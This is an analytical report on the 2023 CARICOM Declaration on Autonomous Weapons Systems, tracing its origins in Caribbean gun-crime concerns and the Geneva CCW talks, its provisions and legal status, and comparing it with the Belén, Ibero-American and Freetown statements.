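# The 2023 CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems

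## Why Caribbean states took up autonomous weapons, 2014 to August 2023

Caribbean Community (CARICOM) states adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems (the Declaration) at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 6 September 2023. In it they asked for a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. CARICOM is a regional organisation with 15 members: 14 independent states, most of them islands, and Montserrat, a British territory. These countries have almost no autonomous weapons. They became interested in the subject because they had long struggled with smuggled guns and gangs, and because they were absent from the talks in Geneva where other governments were discussing the rules.

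### The weapons and the proposed rules

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. As Human Rights Watch (2025) described in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, the system's software identifies a target using input from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and the weapon then fires without anyone reviewing or approving the shot.

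A remotely piloted drone differs from an AWS, even if the aircraft looks the same. The drone's pilot, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, looks at a particular person or vehicle on a screen and decides whether to fire. The user of an AWS decides earlier and less precisely, releasing a weapon into an area against a class of target. CARICOM (2023) made this distinction in the press statement that accompanied the Declaration, saying that the human operator of an AWS does not determine exactly where, when or against what force is used.

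One frequently cited case comes from Libya. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 quoted a UN panel of experts on the fighting there in March 2020. According to the panel, armed drones and loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 (a loitering munition is a small drone that circles until it finds something to strike) attacked retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons among them were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, but this does not establish that any particular strike took place with nobody in control.

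Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General, summarises states' views on the question. Some wanted to keep the word "lethal", while others objected that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design. Several wanted to exclude air and missile defences that armed forces have used for decades without legal controversy. States also disagreed on whether a weapon must contain artificial intelligence to qualify. Several thought negotiations could start without an exact definition.

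Most treaty proposals rest on a standard called meaningful human control: people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force well enough to be responsible for it. This too has no agreed legal definition, but the states' replies in the United Nations report give a fair idea of its usual components:

- Information. The user knows what the system can do and what surrounds it when it operates. Without that, nobody can judge whether an attack would be lawful.
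- Limits on tasks and targets, such as confining a weapon to military vehicles.
- Limits on time, area and scale. An hour over an empty stretch of sea is a very different matter from a week over a city.
- The ability to intervene, by changing the mission or by switching the system off.

Several states added that token human input does not count as control. A person who presses a button but has no real influence on which target the system picks has only nominal control. One dissenting view in the report was that no single standard of control would suit all such weapons. The objection has some force, because even supporters of human control said that its exact nature would depend on the system and the setting. A treaty would have to turn those varying requirements into rules that a commander can follow.

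Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier design. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that the first tier covers the types and uses of AWS that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second sets limits and requirements for all other AWS. Supporters differ on what belongs in the first tier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and would strictly restrict the rest. In March 2026 it was still pressing for a binding treaty of this general shape (ICRC 2026).

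A government can endorse the two tiers and still refuse to negotiate a new treaty. Blanchard and Goussac point out that the structure works equally well in a document that merely describes existing law.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons systems (AWS) mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The protocols apply two older rules of the law of armed conflict, which forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A treaty on AWS could in principle take the form of another protocol.

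Blanchard and Goussac trace the talks from 2013, when the CCW parties agreed, on a suggestion from Brazil and France, to call a meeting of experts. Experts met from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles. Among other things, its members affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to AWS and that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They left open whether the work should lead to a treaty, a political declaration or only a clearer account of existing law.

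They left it open because the CCW decides by consensus, so one party can stop a proposal by objecting. Human Rights Watch says that some states, most notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, have repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, so it is not a neutral source. But Blanchard and Goussac, who do not argue for any one solution, also report that the group reached no consensus on what form the rules should take.

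The consensus rule in Geneva gives Grenada the same veto as the United States, but a veto can only block decisions. This makes it useful to a government that is content with no new rules, but of little use to one that wants some. In September 2023 CARICOM put the number of states calling for treaty negotiations at over 90, and such a majority could not carry a decision in Geneva. In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, every UN member has a seat and the committee decides by vote. States had started to raise AWS there in October 2022, when Austria delivered a joint statement for a group of 70 countries.

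Most Caribbean states were outside the Geneva talks. In July 2023 only four of CARICOM's 14 independent members were parties to the CCW: Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. (The March 2025 list in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), also includes Trinidad and Tobago, but a United Nations treaty record shows that it deposited its papers only on 29 July 2024.) According to UNODA's *Aims and Objectives*, the convention had 126 parties at about that time, and fewer than half the states in certain regions belonged.

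Non-membership explains only part of the silence. The expert group admits states that have not joined the convention, so any Caribbean government could have sent someone to listen and speak, but hardly any did. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, then head of CARICOM's security agency, said in July 2023 that only one Caribbean party and one Caribbean observer state had attended a CCW conference on these weapons since 2014. If his count is right, three of the four parties had stayed away too. The most likely explanation is that small foreign services have few people to spare for long technical meetings in Geneva, whether or not their governments have joined the convention.

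The CCW was also a poor fit for the region because it deals with armed conflict, and the violence that worries Caribbean governments is mostly crime. Their main concern, weapons in the hands of gangs, was at the margin of the agenda in Geneva. CARICOM complained in its September statement that war and the law of war had dominated global discussions of AWS.

### Why a crime agency took the lead

The Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (CARICOM IMPACS), based in Trinidad, was the CARICOM body that took up autonomous weapons. A treaty amendment to make it formally an Institution of the Community was still collecting ratifications in 2024, according to *Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs Deposits Instrument of Ratification* (Trinidad and Tobago's Ministry of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs, 2024). Much of the agency's work concerns guns. It runs the Caribbean Firearms Roadmap with a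 UN regional disarmament centre, and UNODA describes the plan as an effort to speed up action against illicit firearms and ammunition by 2030.

Guns were at the top of the region's political agenda in 2023. On 17 and 18 April the CARICOM Heads of Government met in Port of Spain for a symposium on crime and violence as a public health issue, and they issued two declarations. One dealt with crime as a health problem. In the other, published by the Saint Kitts and Nevis government information service as *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (SKNIS, 2023), the leaders called the increase in illegal gun exports from the United States a direct threat to their democracy and asked Washington to act urgently to stop them. They also lamented how much of their budgets went on security and health care as a result. Washington responded to some degree. CaribMagPlus (2023) reported that the US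 Department of Justice had appointed a coordinator for Caribbean firearms prosecutions, a post the department created that June.

The name for what Caribbean officials feared is diversion, the passing of weapons from lawful holders to unauthorised ones. It is how they understand their gun problem. Other countries make and sell the firearms, some of these leak out of legal trade, and the deaths occur in Kingston or Port of Spain. From there it is a short step to asking what happens when armed drones that find their own targets become cheap. Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas were all dealing with a rise in murders when Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*, described AWS as a formidable challenge for the region. (His article came out of a media project with Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for a treaty.)

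CARICOM had some reason to think small states could write this concern into a treaty, because it had done so once before. The Arms Trade Treaty, which opened for signature in June 2013, regulates international sales of conventional weapons. According to the Bahamas Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Regional Workshop on Practical Reporting for Caribbean States*, the Bahamas and CARICOM negotiated the inclusion of small arms, although the early focus had been on other conventional arms. This is a government's account of its own diplomatic success and may be somewhat overstated, but it helps explain why a region without arms industries would expect to be heard on a weapons treaty.

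### The Port of Spain workshop, July 2023

On 11 and 12 July 2023, IMPACS and the UN disarmament office held an EU-funded workshop in Port of Spain to persuade more CARICOM states to join the CCW. It was one of six such workshops the UN office organised between April 2023 and April 2024; the others were in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Manila, Lomé and Geneva. Several of the arguments CaribMagPlus listed for joining were about standing, including that a CCW party could show its commitment to humanitarian norms and hold other states to account.

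Reginald Armour, the Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the main speech. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*, the fullest account of the day, reports that Armour called AWS "a clear and present danger" and warned that a region that waits to react will never catch up. He gave reporters the example of a child running across the path of a weapon that an algorithm is steering toward its target, with no human in a position to stop it. The example illustrates the last component of human control, the ability to intervene.

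Armour wanted national legislation ready before a problem arose. Richards reported that by September Armour was planning to take recommendations to the Cabinet, and that the country's Law Reform Commission would develop the policy behind a bill. A national law could forbid people to import or own autonomous weapons, but it could not affect how other countries make and sell them. Caribbean gun laws have the same limit. From the region's point of view, this limit is probably the best argument for a treaty.

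He also cited what he called a long-standing tradition among CARICOM states of taking a collective position on most disarmament treaties. The Jamaica Observer also carried the remark in a wire report. It was somewhat at odds with the reason for the workshop, which the organisers had called because most of the region had not joined the treaty under discussion.

Jones, the executive director of IMPACS, said that new weapon technologies raised the question of proliferation to non-state actors such as gangs, and he compared the arrival of AI and robotics with the rise of privately made firearms. He also argued that as long as Caribbean states stayed away from the convention, "our voices are not heard", and the rules would not reflect the region's needs. He wanted non-members to understand the convention and the benefits of joining, and to attend its meetings, so that Caribbean countries would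 "have a seat at the table".

In the press accounts of the workshop, no speaker points to a Caribbean gang that had used or obtained an AWS, so the threat from gangs was still a forecast in July 2023. The forecast was reasonable, since the region had seen one kind of weapon after another arrive from abroad. A government that waited for the first attack would also be too late to shape a treaty. Still, the danger was not on a par with that from smuggled pistols, which were already killing people.

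The argument for joining the CCW to gain a voice has a different weakness. Membership would give the region some influence on the wording of any text, but a handful of states could block a treaty however many Caribbean delegates attended. Negotiations could start only if the objectors changed their minds or supporters found another forum. Some governments were already building pressure outside Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023* (2023) records that in February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a Latin American and Caribbean conference that called for treaty negotiations.

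### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 18 July 2023, a week after the workshop, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council, at its first debate on artificial intelligence, that he would call for states to conclude negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In the same speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he warned that the technical and financial barriers to malicious uses of AI are low, including for criminals and terrorists, which closely matched the Caribbean argument.

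Guterres made the call two days later, on 20 July, when he presented the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* (United Nations, *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief*, 2023). CARICOM's September statement gives the date as 22 July. He had mentioned only a prohibition to the Security Council, but in the brief, which was addressed to all member states, he recommended both tiers. States should prohibit lethal AWS that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict, and they should regulate all other types. His first tier is narrower than the Red Cross's because he did not ask for a ban on every weapon that targets people.

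A Secretary-General can recommend a treaty, but only governments can decide to open negotiations on one. CARICOM governments were due to meet again in Port of Spain on 5 September.

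## What the Declaration says and who adopted it, September 2023

### The conference

The conference met on 5 and 6 September at the Hyatt hotel in Port of Spain, under the title The Human Impacts of Autonomous Weapons. CARICOM IMPACS hosted it with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International. The last two of these four organisers were already campaigning for a treaty, and none of the speakers named by CARICOM or the press argued against one.

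Member governments sent representatives, some from their missions to the United Nations. CARICOM also listed officials from observer countries, the Red Cross, the Caribbean Court of Justice, the regional public health agency and the Regional Security System, a defence and policing arrangement among eastern Caribbean states. It did not say how many of its 15 members took part, which makes it harder to tell who supports the text.

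Michael Jones, the director of IMPACS, said at the opening that AWS would affect how the region polices communities and secures its borders as well as how it fights wars, according to *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region*, a report by Trinidad and Tobago's state broadcaster, TTT. He wanted Caribbean states to have a united voice on the matter.

Richards reported that the governments that spoke differed in emphasis. Trinidad and Tobago stressed the risk of indiscriminate harm to civilians and repeated its support for binding prohibitions and regulations. Belize urged its neighbours to help start negotiations on a treaty to prohibit AWS, and said it was ready to support a declaration setting out a regional position. Barbados was more guarded, acknowledging that these weapons could bring significant military advantage before raising ethical and practical problems, chiefly the loss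 of human control over critical decisions in war.

The most detailed proposal for a treaty came from the Red Cross. In her speech *Regulating autonomous weapons*, Orr (2023), its regional director for the Americas, repeated its call to ban unpredictable AWS and those that target humans directly, and proposed limits on the rest. Armed forces could use them only against clearly military objects such as missiles, tanks or military aircraft, where no civilians are present, within limits of area, time and scale, and under supervision by someone who could switch them off. She reminded the delegates that every CARICOM member state had ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, another weapon whose effects its users cannot adequately control. She also warned that a software update could turn today's remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one. That would complicate any treaty, because an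 inspector could not tell the permitted version from the forbidden one by looking at the aircraft.

Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, spoke mainly about crime. *Caribbean, let's ban lethal autonomous weapons* (Sanders, 2023), a shortened version of his address, describes a drone with face-recognition software that finds and kills a chosen person without being noticed. He argued that drug traffickers could send it after judges, politicians or police officers, and could use other autonomous weapons against power stations, ports and water supplies. Governments would then have to pay for counter-terrorism units and better intelligence, which he said they could not afford.

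Sanders proposed that Caribbean states ban the import of autonomous weapons, punish breaches with heavy fines or long prison terms, and punish actual use even more severely. He also proposed that their leaders call for a treaty at the UN General Assembly. The region could take the first three steps without anyone else's consent. *Armour takes recommendations on 'killer robots' to Cabinet* (Ramdeo, 2023) reported that Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General had already announced plans for legislation at the end of the July workshop. But Sanders also said that the region's open sea borders are extremely hard to police. An import ban would be hard to enforce for that reason, as the region's gun laws already are.

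### The provisions

The organisers posted the Declaration on the conference website. In 2024 CARICOM also sent the United Nations its views on AWS, which the General Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, lists CARICOM's reply and summarises it largely as an account of the Declaration. The reply probably came late, because the United Nations report reproduces the views that arrived by 25 May 2024 and does not include CARICOM's. Quotations from the Declaration in this report come from extracts that CARICOM, Stop Killer Robots and Richards published, and the extracts do not always match.

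According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the states resolve to support "the indispensability of meaningful human control" whenever force is used, and "thereby" to encourage work towards a binding treaty. The treaty is therefore a means of securing human control. The extracts contain no definition of "meaningful human control". In CARICOM's press statement, the states call for the "urgent pursuit" of a treaty, but the word "urgent" is missing from the corresponding sentence in Stop Killer Robots' account and in Richards's article. Either the declaration includes both wordings or someone quoted from a different draft.

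The states then undertake to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable AWS capable of using force without meaningful human control" and systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". These are close to the two bans that Orr had asked for. The word "employed" extends the second ban to a weapon designed to hit vehicles if a commander uses it against a crowd.

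How widely other governments support the ban on targeting people is less clear than campaigners suggest. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that most supporters of a treaty want it. But Automated Decision Research read 58 replies from states and groups of states in 2024 and found that 35 clearly supported a treaty, while only 12 mentioned the need for a ban on AWS that target people. A government may favour the ban and leave it out of a short reply, so 12 is a minimum. Even so, the Caribbean position looks stricter than that of many other governments that support a treaty.

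The states want to regulate all other AWS, but the extracts contain only the phrase "implementing regulations for other forms of AWS". Orr had offered a list of limits on targets, time and area, but the quoted text does not show whether the delegates adopted any of them.

The provision on diversion is the most distinctively Caribbean part of the text. The states want a treaty that takes account of non-proliferation, the risk that weapons will pass to non-state actors, and challenges to "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". Stop Killer Robots quotes a passage that gives "criminals and terrorist groups" as examples of non-state actors, while CARICOM and Richards quote a sentence about the treaty itself that gives "non-state armed groups and terrorist groups". These are probably separate passages, one on the region's worries and one on its demands.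 If so, the declaration mentions criminals as a worry but doesn't name them in its demands. Gangs are non-state actors under either wording, but a diplomat who wanted to keep ordinary crime out of a weapons treaty would notice the omission.

The extracts also do not make clear whose use of AWS the passage on law enforcement refers to. It could mean gangs using them against the police, as Sanders feared, or police forces acquiring them. Jones's remark about policing communities fits both readings. "Takes into consideration" is weak language for the region's main concern. The quoted passages contain no call for export licences, serial numbers, tracing or any other measure that states use to stop weapons from being diverted.

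Another provision calls on states to acknowledge the dangers of unintended escalation and of "digital dehumanisation", a campaigners' term for reducing people to data that a machine sorts into targets and non-targets. It also covers discrimination by race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender, age or other status. Stop Killer Robots quotes a call for "an intersectional approach" to these risks, which considers how several kinds of disadvantage combine in the same person. Richards's version has "digital discrimination" in the same place and doesn't mention an intersectional approach. The conference programme probably influenced the campaigners' version. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons* records that its Geneva director spoke in a session on intersectional perspectives on 6 September, the day the Declaration was adopted.

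The vocabulary reflects a practical worry that software that distinguishes between groups of people can inherit bias from its training data. Most people in the Caribbean belong to groups for which such data has often produced poor results. A full ban on AWS that target people would remove most of this problem from lawful weapons. The provision would still matter if the treaty were weaker than the region wanted, and for police or border systems that the treaty didn't cover.

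The remaining provisions cover how the region should conduct its diplomacy. The states agree to keep a unified stance in all relevant forums and to work with IMPACS on a common position. They encourage "engagement on AWS matters within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums". This is compatible with joining the CCW, which speakers in the same city had urged Caribbean governments to do only two months earlier. The preference for the General Assembly is easy to understand, since only four Caribbean states were parties to the CCW. Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, slightly exaggerates in saying that Caribbean states were not represented there. JURIST's *HRW calls for international treaty to ban ‘killer robots’* (2024) adds that CARICOM endorsed the Belén Communiqué, the statement from Costa Rica's conference in February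 2023.

Finally, the states ask international organisations, development partners, companies and universities for money, technical help and training, so that CARICOM members can "meaningfully engage" in the talks and narrow a technological gap that leaves them more vulnerable. In asking, they frankly admit that they need help to take part, since a right to speak in New York is of limited use to a foreign ministry without the staff to prepare. The region's voice on AWS may therefore depend partly on outside funders, who will have their own views.

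### An illustration: sorting three weapons

CARICOM has not published any sorting of actual weapons into the Declaration's categories, so the sorting here only illustrates how the quoted wording might apply.

The first example is a gun on a warship that tracks incoming missiles by radar and, once the crew has switched it on, fires at them without waiting for an order. It is an AWS by the usual definition. It belongs among the weapons to regulate because it shoots at missiles, not people, and behaves predictably. Systems of this kind generally follow fixed rules, so the same radar signal produces the same response. Several states in the United Nations report wanted to leave missile defences out of the definition, partly because they are predictable. The Declaration's published wording does not exempt missile defences, and it does not settle what should happen if the same gun, in the same automatic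 mode, fires at a crewed aircraft.

Sanders's face-recognition drone is an easier case. Somebody loads a photograph, and the drone searches for a matching face and attacks. A treaty modelled on the Declaration would prohibit it, however accurate the software, because it is designed to apply force against a person. If an operator properly checked each match and gave the order to fire, the drone would not be an AWS and the ban would not apply. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a police version that sprayed tear gas. The ban covers applying "force" and does not mention killing, so it seems to include tear gas, but the extracts do not make clear whether the treaty would govern police work.

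A munition that seeks radars is much harder to classify. The user sends it to an area, where it circles until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar and dives on the source. Its target is an object, but the strike may also kill the radar's crew. Orr wanted to ban weapons that target humans "directly", and she counted tanks and military aircraft, which usually have people inside, as acceptable targets. Under her test, the ban on targeting people does not cover the munition. The quoted text of the Declaration does not include the word "directly", so a strict reader could argue that a commander who sends the munition to kill a radar crew has "employed" it against persons.

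It may also fall under the ban on unpredictable systems, depending on how people use it. It will do what its user expects if it flies for twenty minutes over empty desert with one known radar below. If it flies for six hours over a port city, it might find a radar that someone parked beside a hospital that morning. The Declaration refers to systems "capable of" using force without meaningful human control. Almost any AWS is capable of that if used carelessly, so only the words "unpredictable or uncontrollable" can narrow the ban. Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban a type of weapon or a way of using it.

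### Signatories and legal status

Published accounts disagree on how many states support the Declaration. Human Rights Watch counts 15 Caribbean states that endorsed it. *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, says in its timeline that CARICOM states "sign" the text and elsewhere describes it as a commitment by all fifteen members. But less than a month after the conference, Jamaica's ambassador spoke at the United Nations for "the 14 Member States" of CARICOM (Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*). CARICOM's later statement, *All Disarmament and International Security Agenda Items*, gives the same number.

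The difference between the two figures is almost certainly Montserrat, which belongs to CARICOM but has no seat at the United Nations because it is a British territory. Both figures could have been reached without counting signatures. Calling all 15 members "states" is wrong in any case, because Montserrat is not one. It could not join a treaty on its own, since Britain is responsible for its foreign relations. The Future of Life Institute lists Britain among ten countries that oppose new international law on AWS.

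The Declaration appears to have no signature list. CARICOM's account of the conference describes the "adoption" and "display" of the Declaration but mentions no signing. One photograph shows a junior minister from Trinidad and Tobago with Grenada's ambassador to the United Nations. Another shows the text displayed by Costa Rica's ambassador, an IMPACS official and representatives of the two campaign groups, none of whom could have signed for a Caribbean government. Richards writes that the conference delegates adopted it. It is therefore accurate to say that the Declaration was adopted at a CARICOM conference, but not safe to say that 15 states signed it.

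There is also no evidence that the Heads of Government, CARICOM's highest decision-making body, endorsed the text. By contrast, their declaration on guns that April, as published by SKNIS, begins "We the Heads of Government". The most senior Caribbean politicians CARICOM names at the September conference were ministers from the host country. Delegates may well have had instructions from their capitals. Stop Killer Robots says "a series of consultations" came before the agreement, but does not say who consulted whom.

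The Declaration is a political statement with no legal force. No published extract provides for ratification, and its commitments to "support", "encourage" and "collaborate" would be hard to breach. A Caribbean government that later opposed a treaty would break no law, though it would annoy its neighbours. The commitment to a unified stance still has some value in a forum that votes, where the 14 governments have one vote each.

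### Objections to the standard and to a new treaty

The most serious objections came from outside the region, in replies that governments sent to the United Nations in 2024. These objections apply directly to what CARICOM had asked for, although the governments were not responding to CARICOM in particular.

Australia rejected the human-control standard itself. According to Automated Decision Research's summary, it argued that the law of armed conflict contains "no express" requirement for a weapon to be under human control, and that governments should build a shared understanding of existing law in the CCW before they pursue any new instrument. Brazil replied that the requirement is implicit in existing rules, which oblige every army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and use force only where military necessity demands it. On this view, someone must be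 able to make the judgements these rules require about an actual attack, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot make them.

Australia is right about the text of the law, but this supports its case less than it might seem to. If existing law does not require human control, those who want such control have a reason to write a new rule. The absence of an express rule does not settle whether they should want it. Governments had also already tried talking first, as Australia advised. By 2024 they had been discussing AWS in the CCW for ten years, and in November 2026 they extended the talks for two more years without committing to binding rules, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

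Canada's objection is harder to answer. It did not rule out a treaty, but said it was unclear what gaps in the current framework a new instrument would fill. It preferred to seek consensus first on the "human involvement" (its term for both human judgement and human control) that existing law requires. Brazil's argument is little help here, because when supporters insist that the law already implies human control, they make the gap less obvious. Costa Rica replied in general terms that current law does not have all the answers. Austria argued more specifically that people are very likely to use AWS outside armed conflict, so a treaty should also draw on human rights law and criminal law.

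Austria's answer suits the Caribbean best. The law of armed conflict would not normally apply if a gang killed a judge with a drone in Kingston, but murder is already a crime in Jamaica. Any gap in the law is in the duties of the countries where companies make and sell the drone and its software. CARICOM's case would be stronger if the Declaration spelled those duties out.

Some military powers argue that AWS could reduce casualties by being more precise than soldiers, a claim Sanders reported to the conference. This may be true of some systems in war, and it is a real argument against banning every AWS that targets people. The Future of Life Institute replies that a machine better at telling people apart is also a better tool for targeted killing and genocide. Greater accuracy makes these weapons worse for a region that mainly fears assassination by criminals.

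Even if all these replies succeed, the difficulty remains that gangs do not join treaties. A treaty could make finished weapons harder to obtain by requiring governments to control manufacturers, exporters and their own stockpiles. It would do much less to stop someone who buys an ordinary commercial drone and adds software and explosives at home.

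## The Declaration compared with other regional statements, 2023 and after

Other groups of states had asked for a treaty before Caribbean governments did. The African Group had asked for one in Geneva in 2021, and so had the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 states. In 2023, governments began to hold regional conferences on AWS outside Geneva, and several of these ended in a joint text. Much, but not all, of the Declaration repeats what other governments had already agreed.

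### The Belén Communiqué, February 2023

Costa Rica and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, hosted the earliest of these conferences in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. The delegates adopted the Belén Communiqué, a political statement with no legal force. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by two Human Rights Watch staff, quotes its main commitment, to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The states also called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" to keep warfare from becoming more dehumanised and to hold individuals and states accountable.

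The communiqué left the choice of forum open, mentioning the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago said at the conference that they would welcome action elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Costa Rica chose the General Assembly, where it announced in September 2023 that it would table a resolution with Austria and Mexico, in line with what states had agreed at Belén.

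Sources differ slightly on how many states joined the text. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* and Moyes both give 33, while Just Security gives "over 30". Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that only 29 Latin American and Caribbean states took part in the conference, so a few governments may have added their names without attending.

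Whether 31 or 33 states endorsed the communiqué, at least 12 of CARICOM's 14 independent members were among them. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, and only 19 are outside CARICOM. If all 33 endorsed it, so did all 14 CARICOM members. Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, and Trinidad and Tobago were certainly present. Nearly all the governments behind the Declaration had therefore called for a treaty six months before it was issued in Port of Spain.

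### The Ibero-American summit, March 2023

A month later, on 25 March, the leaders of the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America and Europe met in Santo Domingo, in the Dominican Republic. No CARICOM member belongs to this group. Their statement, the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), largely repeats the Belén Communiqué in Spanish. It contains, nearly word for word, every passage that Just Security quotes from Belén, and the leaders wrote that they were echoing the earlier text.

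The leaders dropped the word "urgent" from the Belén Communiqué's call for "urgent negotiation". They recognised "the need for new actions" to promote negotiation but did not promise to act. They also noted that a group of states had already drafted a sixth CCW protocol on these weapons, and they wanted discussions to continue in the CCW and other forums.

The statement has higher political rank than the others because it was issued in the name of heads of state and government. Spain and Portugal's support also extended the demand for a treaty beyond the Americas. The softer wording was quite possibly needed to secure the backing of both the leaders and these two countries, although the text contains no explanation for it.

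Other bodies in the Americas issued statements on AWS in 2023. In her speech at Port of Spain, Orr named the Organization of American States, the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament.

### The Manila meeting, December 2023

After the Port of Spain conference in September, the next regional gathering was in December in the Philippines, which had sent an observer to San José. The Philippine government already favoured a treaty. BusinessMirror's *PHL lobbies UN for rules on devt, use of killer robots* (2023) reported that the country's foreign secretary, Enrique Manalo, had asked the General Assembly in September to start negotiations on binding rules. The newspaper expected the December meeting to "craft rules" for these weapons.

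In *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), the country's Department of Foreign Affairs describes a meeting in Makati City on 13 and 14 December about the ethical, economic, social and humanitarian aspects of these weapons. Participants represented more than 30 countries, according to the department's *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023). The organisers planned a report summarising the participants' views, which would not commit any government to them. There is no sign that the governments adopted a joint declaration like CARICOM's.

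That is not surprising, because CARICOM has a secretariat, a security agency and members that often take common positions on disarmament, while the Indo-Pacific is a label for a very large part of the world. It includes Australia, China, India and South Korea, all of which Just Security lists among the countries investing heavily in military AI.

The meeting raised local concerns, much as the Caribbean one had. The Philippine Mission in Geneva's *Philippines elevates voices from Indo-Pacific on the issue of autonomous weapons systems* reports that Philippine diplomats later presented these concerns, including the effects of AWS on maritime security and the marine environment, to delegates in Geneva.

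### The Freetown Communiqué, April 2024

Sierra Leone hosted a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* describes it as the first African meeting on autonomous weapons. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), representatives of the member states committed themselves to support "the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations. Like the Declaration, the communiqué is a political commitment by government representatives. It does not give the number of member states present.

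The Freetown statement is the one most similar to the Declaration. The delegates feared that AWS would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach "transnational criminal networks, terrorists, and other non-state armed groups". They linked this fear to their region's experience of armed conflict and terrorism, which poor international regulation of the arms trade had made worse. IMPACS could have made the same argument about the Caribbean, with gang violence in place of terrorism.

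The delegates mentioned Belén and the CARICOM Declaration. They also cited two African precedents from 2021: a statement by the African Group and a resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They were more cautious than CARICOM about regional unity. They endorsed "the process of working towards" a common position, whereas the Caribbean states had agreed to keep a unified stance in every relevant forum.

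### Regional activity in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* singled out for praise the regional declarations of the Latin American and Caribbean states, CARICOM and ECOWAS. Manila was not among them, which is consistent with its lack of an agreed text.

Regional bodies have continued to discuss AWS. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026), an Austrian ambassador speaking as a guest, commended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue centred on Southeast Asia, for putting AWS on the agenda of a disarmament meeting. The speech does not represent the position of the forum's members. Supporters of negotiations have also been collecting signatures across regions. In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert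 group's draft, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number a year later at more than 70.

### The texts side by side

The table leaves out Manila, which produced no joint wording to compare. The entries for Belén and Port of Spain rest on published quotations.

| | Belén, Feb 2023 | Ibero-American summit, Mar 2023 | Port of Spain, Sept 2023 | Freetown, Apr 2024 |
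|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty demanded | Yes, "urgent negotiation" | Yes, without "urgent" | Yes ("urgent" in CARICOM's version only) | Yes, "urgent negotiation" |
| Prohibitions named | None in the quotations | None | Unpredictable or uncontrollable AWS; AWS used against people | None |
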